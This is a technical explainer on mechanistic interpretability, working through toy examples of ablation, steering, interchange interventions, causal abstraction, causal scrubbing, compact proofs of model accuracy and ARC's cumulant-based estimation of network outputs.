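Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The key next to the counter" or "The keys next to the counter". Its activation at the subject has three coordinates, $(n, m, u)$. Both $n$ and $m$ are 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and $u$ is 0 on all ordinary text. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is

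$$D = n + 2u$$

The model uses $n$ but not $m$, although a probe can read the subject's number from either. The coordinate $u$ is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it never varies on ordinary text. The table shows how various changes affect the sentence with "key".

| Change | Activation | $D$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1, -1, 0)$ | −1 | is |
| Ablate $n$ (set it to its average) | $(0, -1, 0)$ | 0 | undecided |
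| Ablate $m$ | $(-1, 0, 0)$ | −1 | is |
| Steer by adding 1 to $u$ | $(-1, -1, 1)$ | 1 | are |
| Copy $n$ from the sentence with "keys" | $(1, -1, 0)$ | 1 | are |
| Copy $m$ from the sentence with "keys" | $(-1, 1, 0)$ | −1 | is |
| Copy the component along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | are |

Ablation removes a feature by setting it to a fixed value. Here it shows that the model needs $n$ to choose a verb and doesn't need $m$. It does not show that $n$ represents grammatical number, since ablating any quantity the choice depends on could leave the model undecided. The result also depends on the fixed value. If $n$ were 4 for singular and 6 for plural, and the model compared it with 5, then setting $n$ to its average would leave the model undecided, but setting it to zero would imitate a strongly singular subject. A feature may still be used even if ablating it has no effect. If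 a later layer used $m$ whenever $n$ was missing, ablating $n$ would change nothing.

Steering adds a vector to the activation. Adding 1 to $u$ turns "is" into "are", although the model doesn't normally use $u$ to choose between them. Steering can therefore show that a direction is able to control the output, but not that it normally does.

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour. For the same behaviour, seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The effect of a vector also varied from text to text. Steering was more reliable when the differences between training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples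 with the behaviour from those without it. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the model's representation poorly. That is plausible, though training examples that express a behaviour inconsistently could produce the same pattern.

An interchange intervention copies part of an activation from a run on one text, the source, into a run on another, the base. Copying $n$ from "keys" makes the model answer "are", and copying $m$ doesn't change the answer. Unlike steering, this uses a value that the network itself produced, and it comes with a definite prediction of the output. But the resulting activation can be unnatural. Copying $n$ gives the activation $(1, -1, 0)$, with a plural $n$ and a singular $m$, a combination that no sentence produces. This would matter if a later layer compared $n$ and $m$.

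The last row of the table is more troubling because the intervention succeeds every time along a direction that combines a coordinate the model does not use with one that is always zero. The plural activation minus the singular one is $(2, 2, 0)$, and its component along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ is $(0, 1, 1)$. Adding this component to the singular activation gives $D = 1$. Copying from the singular activation to the plural one turns "are" into "is". Ablating both $m$ and $u$ has no effect on ordinary sentences.

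### Matching a network to an algorithm

A trace makes claims about several features at once. Causal abstraction is a way to state what it would take for all of them to be right. It requires a high-level algorithm, a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and agreement between the two after interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

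$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ in a stated set. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega(i)$ is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to $i$. The layer-by-layer argument for a trace needs its relations to hold on ordinary runs. Causal abstraction needs them to hold after interventions as well.

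For example, take an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It sets $B_1 = 1$ if $x_1 = x_2$ and $B_2 = 1$ if $x_3 = x_4$, and sets them to 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. A simplified version of the network that Geiger and colleagues match to this algorithm begins with four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

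Let $p$ be the sum of the first two neurons and $q$ the sum of the last two. The network's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

The map gives $B_1 = 1$ if the first two neurons are equal, $B_2 = 1$ if the last two are equal, and an answer of 1 if the output is 0.

We can test $B_1$ with the base $(0,0,0,0)$ and the source $(1,0,0,0)$. Copying the values of the first two neurons from the source into the base gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the network outputs 0.01, which the map translates to the answer 0. In the algorithm, copying $B_1 = 0$ from the source into the base gives $B_1 \neq B_2$, so the answer is also 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

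*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own group of neurons, and the groups can't overlap. In the example, $B_1$ gets the first two neurons and $B_2$ the last two.

### Distributed alignment search

Networks seldom give each variable its own neurons. Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others therefore developed distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of the activation space that puts the variable into the first $k$ coordinates. If $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of the rotation matrix $R$, the interchange intervention is

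$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The matrix $R_k^\top R_k$ projects onto the chosen subspace, so the formula replaces the base's component there and leaves everything else unchanged. The method then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the network assign a high probability to the algorithm's answer after the intervention, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

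In the example with "key" and "keys", the best single direction is about $(0.71, 0.44, 0.55)$, which mixes all three coordinates. It gives $D \approx 3.2$, while copying the coordinate $n$ gives $D = 1$. The training objective rewards a larger margin, so this search wouldn't find $n$. This happens because the search optimises control over the output, and a dormant coordinate can add to that control.

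Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that copying a subspace can create an illusion, in which the change works through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be valid even if it involves directions that later layers ignore, because a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions.

The example supports both points. Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ also involves the ignored coordinate $m$, but the result is not illusory because it is $(1, 1, 0)$, exactly the activation for "keys". Copying along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(-1, 0, 1)$, which no sentence produces. Checking whether the changed activation resembles a natural one helps to distinguish the two cases, while looking at the output alone does not.

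### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation over a whole dataset. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022. The hypothesis must specify which parts of the network compute which features and which parts don't matter. For each text in the dataset, the researcher replaces the activation of every part with that part's activation on another, randomly chosen text. If the part supposedly computes a feature, the other text must have the same value of that feature. If the part supposedly doesn't matter, any text will do. One can then measure how much of the behaviour survives:

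$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{scrubbed}} - m_{\text{random}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average performance, and $m_{\text{random}}$ is the performance when the output comes from a random text.

Suppose half of the sentences have plural subjects, and let $m$ be the average logit difference in favour of the correct verb, which is 1 for the intact model and 0 for random outputs. Under the hypothesis that only the coordinate $n$ matters and that it carries the subject's number, $n$ comes from another sentence whose subject has the same number, and the share recovered is 100 per cent. Under the hypothesis that only the unused coordinate matters, $n$ can come from any sentence, and the share recovered is 0.

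The method also works for nonlinear decompositions. It requires a way of writing the computation that gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but the pieces can be any functions. For an MLP $F$ and a proposed description $f$, one can always write

$$F(h) = f(h) + \big(F(h) - f(h)\big)$$

and claim that the second term doesn't matter. Take the earlier example of an MLP that squares its input and a description that doubles it. For $h = 1$ the remainder is −1, and for $h = 3$ it is 3. If the two inputs exchange remainders, the output becomes 5 in both cases instead of 1 and 9, so the claim fails. An attribution graph would not reveal this, because its error nodes keep the remainders fixed. Products work similarly. If $F(h) = f(h)\,g(h)$, the researcher can replace each factor separately.

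A false hypothesis can still pass if its errors cancel. Describe the unused and dormant coordinates of the verb example by their sum and difference,

$$s = \frac{m + u}{\sqrt2}, \qquad t = \frac{m - u}{\sqrt2}$$

so that $D = n + \sqrt2\,s - \sqrt2\,t$. Now consider the hypothesis that $s$ alone carries the subject's number and that $n$ and $t$ don't matter. Take $n$ and $t$ from a random sentence. If that sentence is plural, they contribute $1 - 1 = 0$, and if it is singular they contribute $-1 + 1 = 0$. What remains is $\sqrt2\,s$, which gives the correct verb with the correct margin. The share recovered is 100 per cent, although $n$ is the coordinate that decides the verb on ordinary text. The hypothesis wrongly ignores $n$, which supports the right verb, and wrongly ignores $t$, which opposes it by the same amount.

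Taking $n$ and $t$ from two separate sentences partly exposes the mistake. The model then picks the wrong verb in a quarter of cases. But the score based on the average logit difference is still 100 per cent, because errors of $+2$ and $-2$ are equally common. A researcher would have to look at the individual errors to notice the mistake.

### Why a sufficiently flexible map fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but many features are curves or other nonlinear functions of the activation. It seems natural to allow nonlinear maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what goes wrong if the map may be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

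- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
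- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task is a causal abstraction of the network under some map. This result applies to interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain such interventions.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, and its main idea is a lookup table. It numbers all the texts, and the map turns the activation for text 5 into $(5, 5)$, the activation for text 8 into $(8, 8)$, and so on. The first coordinate identifies the text, so it determines the value of any variable, such as whether the text contains a prime number of letters.

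Copying the first coordinate from text 8 into text 5 gives $(8, 5)$. No text produces this point, so we can choose which activation it corresponds to. We choose one for which the network outputs the algorithm's answer for text 5 with the variable set to its value from text 8. Each answer has uncountably many suitable activations and there are only countably many pairs of texts, so we can give each pair its own activation and keep the map invertible. Every intervention now agrees with the algorithm, although we have learned nothing about how the network processes text.

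This proves that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and used the earlier task with Alice and Bob, where the answer is the name that the text has not repeated. Their algorithm picks the name using a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA.

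The language models were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible enough map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. The algorithm also aligned with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task, though less accurately than with their randomly initialised versions.

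The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before, during and after that point, so its accuracy doesn't indicate when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

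An eight-layer map is a neural network trained on data that contain the right answers, so it can learn to move an activation to wherever the random model produces the right name. Sparse autoencoders can also score well on random transformers, but here the misleading score comes from an intervention, which was supposed to be a more reliable test than reading a feature.

### Simpler maps

The obvious remedy is to limit the map's complexity, but nobody knows where to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two equalities have the same truth value, as the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ does. Accuracy fell substantially at the third layer when they used rotations, but was nearly perfect at every layer when they used nonlinear maps. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the third layer stores the equalities nonlinearly, so that the rotation misses them,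 or whether the nonlinear map does part of the computation itself.

The dilemma in the title is that a strict limit on the map can make the test miss real nonlinear features, while a loose one can make the test trivial. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear. They are inclined to trust the linear result for the task with names because its accuracy follows the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model.

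Linear maps have a problem of their own. If an invertible linear map isolates one coordinate, copying that coordinate has the effect

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + w\,\big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big), \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

where $r$ is a read direction and $w$ a write direction. A rotation forces the two to be the same. A general linear map can read one thing and write another. In the verb example, $r = (0, 1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1, 10)$ satisfy the condition. The intervention then reads the unused coordinate and changes the dormant one by up to 20.

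In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It pairs a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can always connect the two directions if the inputs form tight enough groups along the separating direction. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

They then found parasite features in trained models. Each map rotated the activation and then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, one such map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that neither English nor the model follows.

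The other example is easier to mistake for a discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B might do the same, and a published benchmark includes the carried digit as a plausible feature. Searches for it using rotations had failed, but a search using the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Copying the feature's value from $18 + 11$, which needs no carrying, into $27 + 64$ changed the answer from 91 to 81, as expected if the model carries the one.

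To check whether the model uses this feature, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane they had found. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carried digit from sums without one, but moving activations along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural in subject–verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs was aligned with the one that changed the output. They also removed the carried-digit plane. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1.

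This is good evidence that the model can add without the plane, but, as they acknowledge, other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation. Their definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, and they give only sufficient conditions for causal independence. The case of gender and verbs is clear because we know the rule is false, but for the carried digit we have to rely on the geometry and the ablation.

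Also limiting the size of the map doesn't solve the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. If $r$ and $w$ have length at most 1, the condition $r \cdot w = 1$ means they must be equal, so the map can no longer amplify a small difference. But the misleading direction $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ in the verb example already has $r = w$, so this limit doesn't rule it out.

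### Unseen inputs

A lookup table should fail on texts that it doesn't contain, so another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise suggest linking the question of which maps to allow to generalisation and prediction. How much such a test helps depends on how new the inputs are. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from test sentences that the map had not seen, but it had seen the names in them. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and accuracy on the test sentences was low. A rule about the order of names should work for any names, so the low accuracy is a strong sign that the map had learned something else.

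A map can also fail on new inputs because training didn't find the right one, or fail to match an algorithm because it isn't flexible enough. For the network that compares equalities, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first input, and even nonlinear maps scored only about 50 per cent. When trained on just 1,000 examples, the same kind of map scored over 99 per cent on those examples. The low score on the full dataset was therefore probably due to the map's limited capacity, and not evidence against the algorithm.

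Parasite features are harder to rule out this way because, unlike lookup tables, they can generalize. If one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects in general, and another changes the verb in general, their combination also works on new sentences. The parasitic maps did succeed on test sets not used in their training. Detecting them requires a different test, such as ablating the whole plane or checking whether an intermediate-layer feature that should change with the output does so.

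### Six levels of claim about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about a feature. The last column applies each claim to the subject's number in the verb example.

| Level | Claim | In the verb example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation | True of $n$ and of $m$ |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reads the number perfectly from either |
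| L3, identification | The activations reveal the feature's own direction, up to sign and scale | Fails for $n$ and $m$ separately, because they are always equal |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour | Rebuilding it as $\pm(1, 1, 0)$ preserves the verb |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway | Copying $n$ changes the verb without involving $u$ |
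| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to construct it | $D = n + 2u$ predicts "is" if $n$ becomes 1 and $u$ becomes −1 |

Each level needs different evidence, and meeting one doesn't always mean meeting all the earlier ones. In the example, an experimenter who can change $n$ and $m$ separately can establish L5 for $n$, even though the activations alone don't satisfy L3. A reconstruction can also satisfy L4 without showing which coordinate the model uses.

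L5 requires an intervention to work "through the claimed pathway." Copying along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ changes the verb every time but works through the dormant coordinate, so it doesn't support the claim that this direction carries the subject's number. The flexible maps for random Pythia models also controlled the output perfectly, but they failed on new names, which counts against any claim at L6.

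Researchers used their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines to predict correctly that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the line breaks. In that respect, the account comes closer to L6 than the other traces of language models do.

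## Can the output correlation be derived from the weights and the features?

An output correlation is a correlation, over a stated set of texts, between some property $a$ of the text and the model's output $y$. A trace accounts for this correlation only if the correlation follows from the trace. A complete trace should predict how strong the correlation is without anyone running the model to measure it.

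### One relation, several correlations

In the toy model that answers "cone" after "ice cream", the logit is $y = 2ab$, where $a$ is 1 if the first token is "ice" and $b$ is 1 if the second is "cream". Suppose each is 1 in half of the texts, independently of the other. The product $ab$ is then 1 in a quarter of the texts, so $y$ has mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac34$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, y) = \mathbb{E}[ay] - \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[y] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$$

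Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$, gives a correlation of $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$.

If "cream" follows "ice" in every text and never occurs otherwise, then $b = a$, and the correlation is 1. In general, let $p$ be the share of "ice" texts that continue with "cream". As long as half of all texts have "ice",

$$\mathrm{corr}(a, y) = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2 - p}}$$

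which is 0.23 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.82 for $p = 0.8$. The model is the same in every case. To predict the correlation, we need both the relation, which comes from the weights, and the joint distribution of $a$ and $b$, which comes from the texts.

A measured correlation doesn't identify the relation either. When $b = a$, the output's correlation with $a$ is 1 for models that compute $2a$, $2b$ and $2ab$, even though the model that computes $2b$ doesn't use $a$. On texts where $a$ and $b$ are independent, the correlations are 1, 0 and 0.58, so measuring on a different set of texts can distinguish explanations that fit the first set equally well.

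### Exclusive or

Linear relations are easy to chain. If $y = \sum_j c_j f_j$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, y) = \sum_j c_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(a, f_j)$$

so a table of covariances at one layer gives the covariances at the next. With nonlinear relations, such a table may not be enough.

Let $y$ be the exclusive or of $a$ and $b$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons can compute it:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

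If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 half the time, then $y$ is also 1 half the time, whatever the value of $a$. Its correlation with $a$ is 0, and so is its correlation with $b$. The means and covariances of $a$, $b$ and $y$ are those of three independent coin tosses, even though any two of the values determine the third. The difference first shows up in a third-order moment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - \tfrac12)(b - \tfrac12)(y - \tfrac12)\big] = -\tfrac18$$

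For independent coins this would be 0.

Leaving out this number causes an error one layer later. Suppose the next layer computes $z$, the exclusive or of $a$ and $y$. This undoes the previous step, so $z = b$, and the correlation between $b$ and $z$ is 1. Someone who passed on only the means and covariances would see that $b$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $y$ and would predict a correlation of 0.

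Third-order moments are not enough for longer chains of exclusive ors, because the relation between $k$ independent inputs and their output can be detected only in a moment of order $k + 1$. Keeping every moment is impractical, since a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has about 8 million distinct covariances and 11 billion distinct third-order moments. A trace can identify the few that matter, such as the one for $a$, $b$ and $y$.

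### Compact proofs

Running a model on every input can prove a claim about all inputs, but the proof is very long. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether an explanation of the model can shorten it. The paper assesses a proof by how much computation it takes and how close its guaranteed accuracy is to the model's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these criteria also measure the explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

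Their models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model is a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. On average, the 151 trained models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The explanation makes it unnecessary to check most of these inputs. Gross and colleagues show that, because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can cause an error only if one of them would do so by itself. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

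Some proofs are even shorter because they bound parts of the model separately or replace matrices with simple approximations. Causal scrubbing replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant parts of a model with random values from other texts, but a proof must hold even if the unexplained parts take the worst possible values.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
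| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound some parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages between parts | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Add a simple approximation of the path that skips the head | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Moving averages between parts improves the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose two parts of a logit both depend on the largest number. For small values both contribute 0, and for large values one contributes 10 and the other about −10. Their sum is always close to 0, but if we bound them separately, their worst cases are 0 and about −10, which add up to about −10. If we first move the second part's average for each value of the largest number into the first part, the large contributions cancel, and only the small variation around the average needs a worst-case bound.

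Unexplained errors are harder to deal with. The matrix that determines the attention scores has one component about 620 times as large as the next, so that component alone approximates the matrix well. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A hundred errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, though with random signs they typically add up to 0.1. The proof has to allow for 1 unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. The error bounds along a trace grow so large for the same reason.

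A guarantee of accuracy also limits the output correlation. Suppose a proof shows that, on at least 95 per cent of texts, the "and" relation correctly predicts whether the toy model outputs "cone". If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 half the time, the correlation between "ice" and the answer "cone" must lie between 0.44 and 0.65. If the guarantee covered only 70 per cent of texts, the correlation could be negative.

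### Proofs for other networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy that took less computation than trying every input. The new paper's explanation gave a guarantee that could be computed three times faster than trying every input, and for 45 per cent of the trained networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent.

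The program that checks the proof doesn't rely on the explanation being true. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the right answer's margin over the other answers in that network, and checks that the real network's deviations are too small to change the result. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can never raise it above the true accuracy. Searches for a map between a network and an algorithm lack this protection, because a flexible enough map can make a false explanation look perfect.

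*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to MLPs, using the explanation that the neurons of a modular-addition network approximate an integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under a curve whose slope never exceeds 2, so the widths of the rectangles bound the error for all pairs of numbers at once. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

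These proofs all rely on explanations that people worked out by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of latents. Each layer enlarges the existing error and adds new error, so the error bound grows from layer to layer, as it does along a trace. Part of the new error comes from interactions, where several latents together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The "and" neuron is an extreme case, since neither input does anything alone.

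In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest latent contribution to a neuron made up, on average, 30 per cent of the total size of all the latents' contributions. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 80 per cent but increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

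Proofs about larger transformers currently make narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for mechanisms inside pretrained transformers, but they cover only small changes around one input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver either confirms a claim about a circuit on a declared set of inputs or returns a counterexample. One of the paper's methods replaces the circuit's attention mechanism with a symbolic program, so the guarantee applies to a modified model.

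### Passing on a distribution

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates for the typical case might avoid the problem of worst-case errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing such estimates. Its algorithms start with an approximate description of the input distribution and use the weights to calculate a description of the activations at each following layer, without running the network on any examples. This is again an induction over layers, but the description at each layer covers all inputs at once.

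The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants contain what these leave out of a three-way product:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = {}& \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y,Z) + \kappa(Y)\kappa(X,Z) \\ & + \kappa(Z)\kappa(X,Y) + \kappa(X,Y,Z)\end{aligned}$$

In the exclusive-or example, $a$, $b$ and $y$ are never all 1, so the left side is 0. The means are $\tfrac12$ and the covariances are 0, so $0 = \tfrac18 + \kappa(a,b,y)$ and the third cumulant is $-\tfrac18$. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are 0, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances treats the activations as Gaussian.

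Weight matrices cause no difficulty, because a cumulant of weighted sums is a weighted sum of cumulants. Activation functions require an approximation. Take the "and" neuron $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, again with independent inputs that are each 1 half the time. The sum inside the ReLU has mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12$. If we treat it as Gaussian together with $a$, we get

| | Gaussian estimate | True value |
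|---|---|---|
| Mean of $c$ | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Variance of $c$ | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Covariance of $a$ and $c$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Correlation of $a$ and $c$ | 0.61 | 0.58 |

This is a good estimate, considering that $a$ and $b$ take only two values each.

For the second exclusive or, the Gaussian estimate of the covariance between $b$ and $z$ is 0, while the true value is 0.25. Let $s = a + y$, and let $g$ be the function of $s$ that the two neurons compute. The leading correction from the third cumulants is

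$$\tfrac12\, \kappa(b, s, s)\; \mathbb{E}[g''(s)] \approx \tfrac12 \times (-0.25) \times (-0.92) \approx 0.12$$

Here $\kappa(b,s,s) = 2\kappa(a,b,y)$, and $g''$ measures how sharply $g$ bends. The third cumulant recovers the right sign and about half of the size.

### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this method on MLPs with random weights. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and every layer has the same width $n$. Given a particular set of weights, the algorithm estimates the average of each output over all inputs. They compared it with ordinary sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs.

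In random networks of large width $n$, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so powers of it soon become negligible. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with $n$, so terms that repeat a neuron need special treatment. When Wu and colleagues omitted it, the error stopped falling as width increased. With it, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$ if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$.

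They prove that their best version needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while sampling needs $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and an error target of order $1/n^2$ or less.

Their experiments used ReLU networks, mostly with a width of 256. The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

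The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method kept its relative error below 30 per cent even for probabilities around two in a million. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event. This matters to ARC, which wants to estimate the risk that a model will do something catastrophic on rare inputs.

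The problem is still much simpler than predicting an output correlation in a language model. The networks have no attention, the inputs are noise, and the weights are untrained. The target is also just the average output, whereas a covariance with an input property requires the average of a product, $\mathbb{E}[ay]$. Wu and colleagues note that quantities that depend on both the input and the output may take more work.

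### From random to trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the larger project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the "base case", since every network starts out random. The "inductive step" would be a method for updating the estimate after each training step. This induction is over training steps, whereas the induction in a trace is over layers. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder and does not yet have a method for it.

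Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, as in a network that learns exclusive or. An algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants would then miss what the network has learned, so it needs some advice about which ones to keep. ARC conjectures that suitable advice always exists. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle and sets it out in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that the estimator

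- takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network,
- has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves in that time, and
- is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with an example. Suppose the initial estimate of a function's average output is 0, and then 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs are checked and each gives 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

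An explanation could meet all the conditions stated so far by containing the right answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. A similar requirement makes sense for a trace, which should predict the correlation on many sets of texts, not only the one where someone has already measured it. However, ARC's explanations don't have to be made of features that people can recognise, and they could be as large and as hard to understand as the network itself.

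Work on trained networks is at an early stage. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer MLPs with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. Tracking low-order cumulants is not expected to work for these networks. The proposed method instead stores a polynomial approximation of the network as advice and uses it to calculate the output's cumulants. If the hidden layer is enormous compared to the input, brute force is enough. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for an efficient method.

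### The 2026 estimation contest

Even the base case is not fully solved for deep networks. ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows, and in 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest platform AIcrowd to find better ones. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average outputs within a fixed computing budget, using any method, including sampling.

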